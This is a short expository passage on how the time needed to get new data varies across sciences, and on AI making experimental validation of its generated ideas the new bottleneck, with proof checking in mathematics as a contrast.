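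Sciences differ widely in how long researchers must wait for new data. A theoretical physicist, or an astronomer searching existing telescope observations, may wait very little, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore speed up parts of a science quickly and lengthen the queue of ideas waiting to be tested by experiment. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, already describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Lean removed much of that bottleneck in mathematics by checking proofs automatically, but no program can certify that a drug works.
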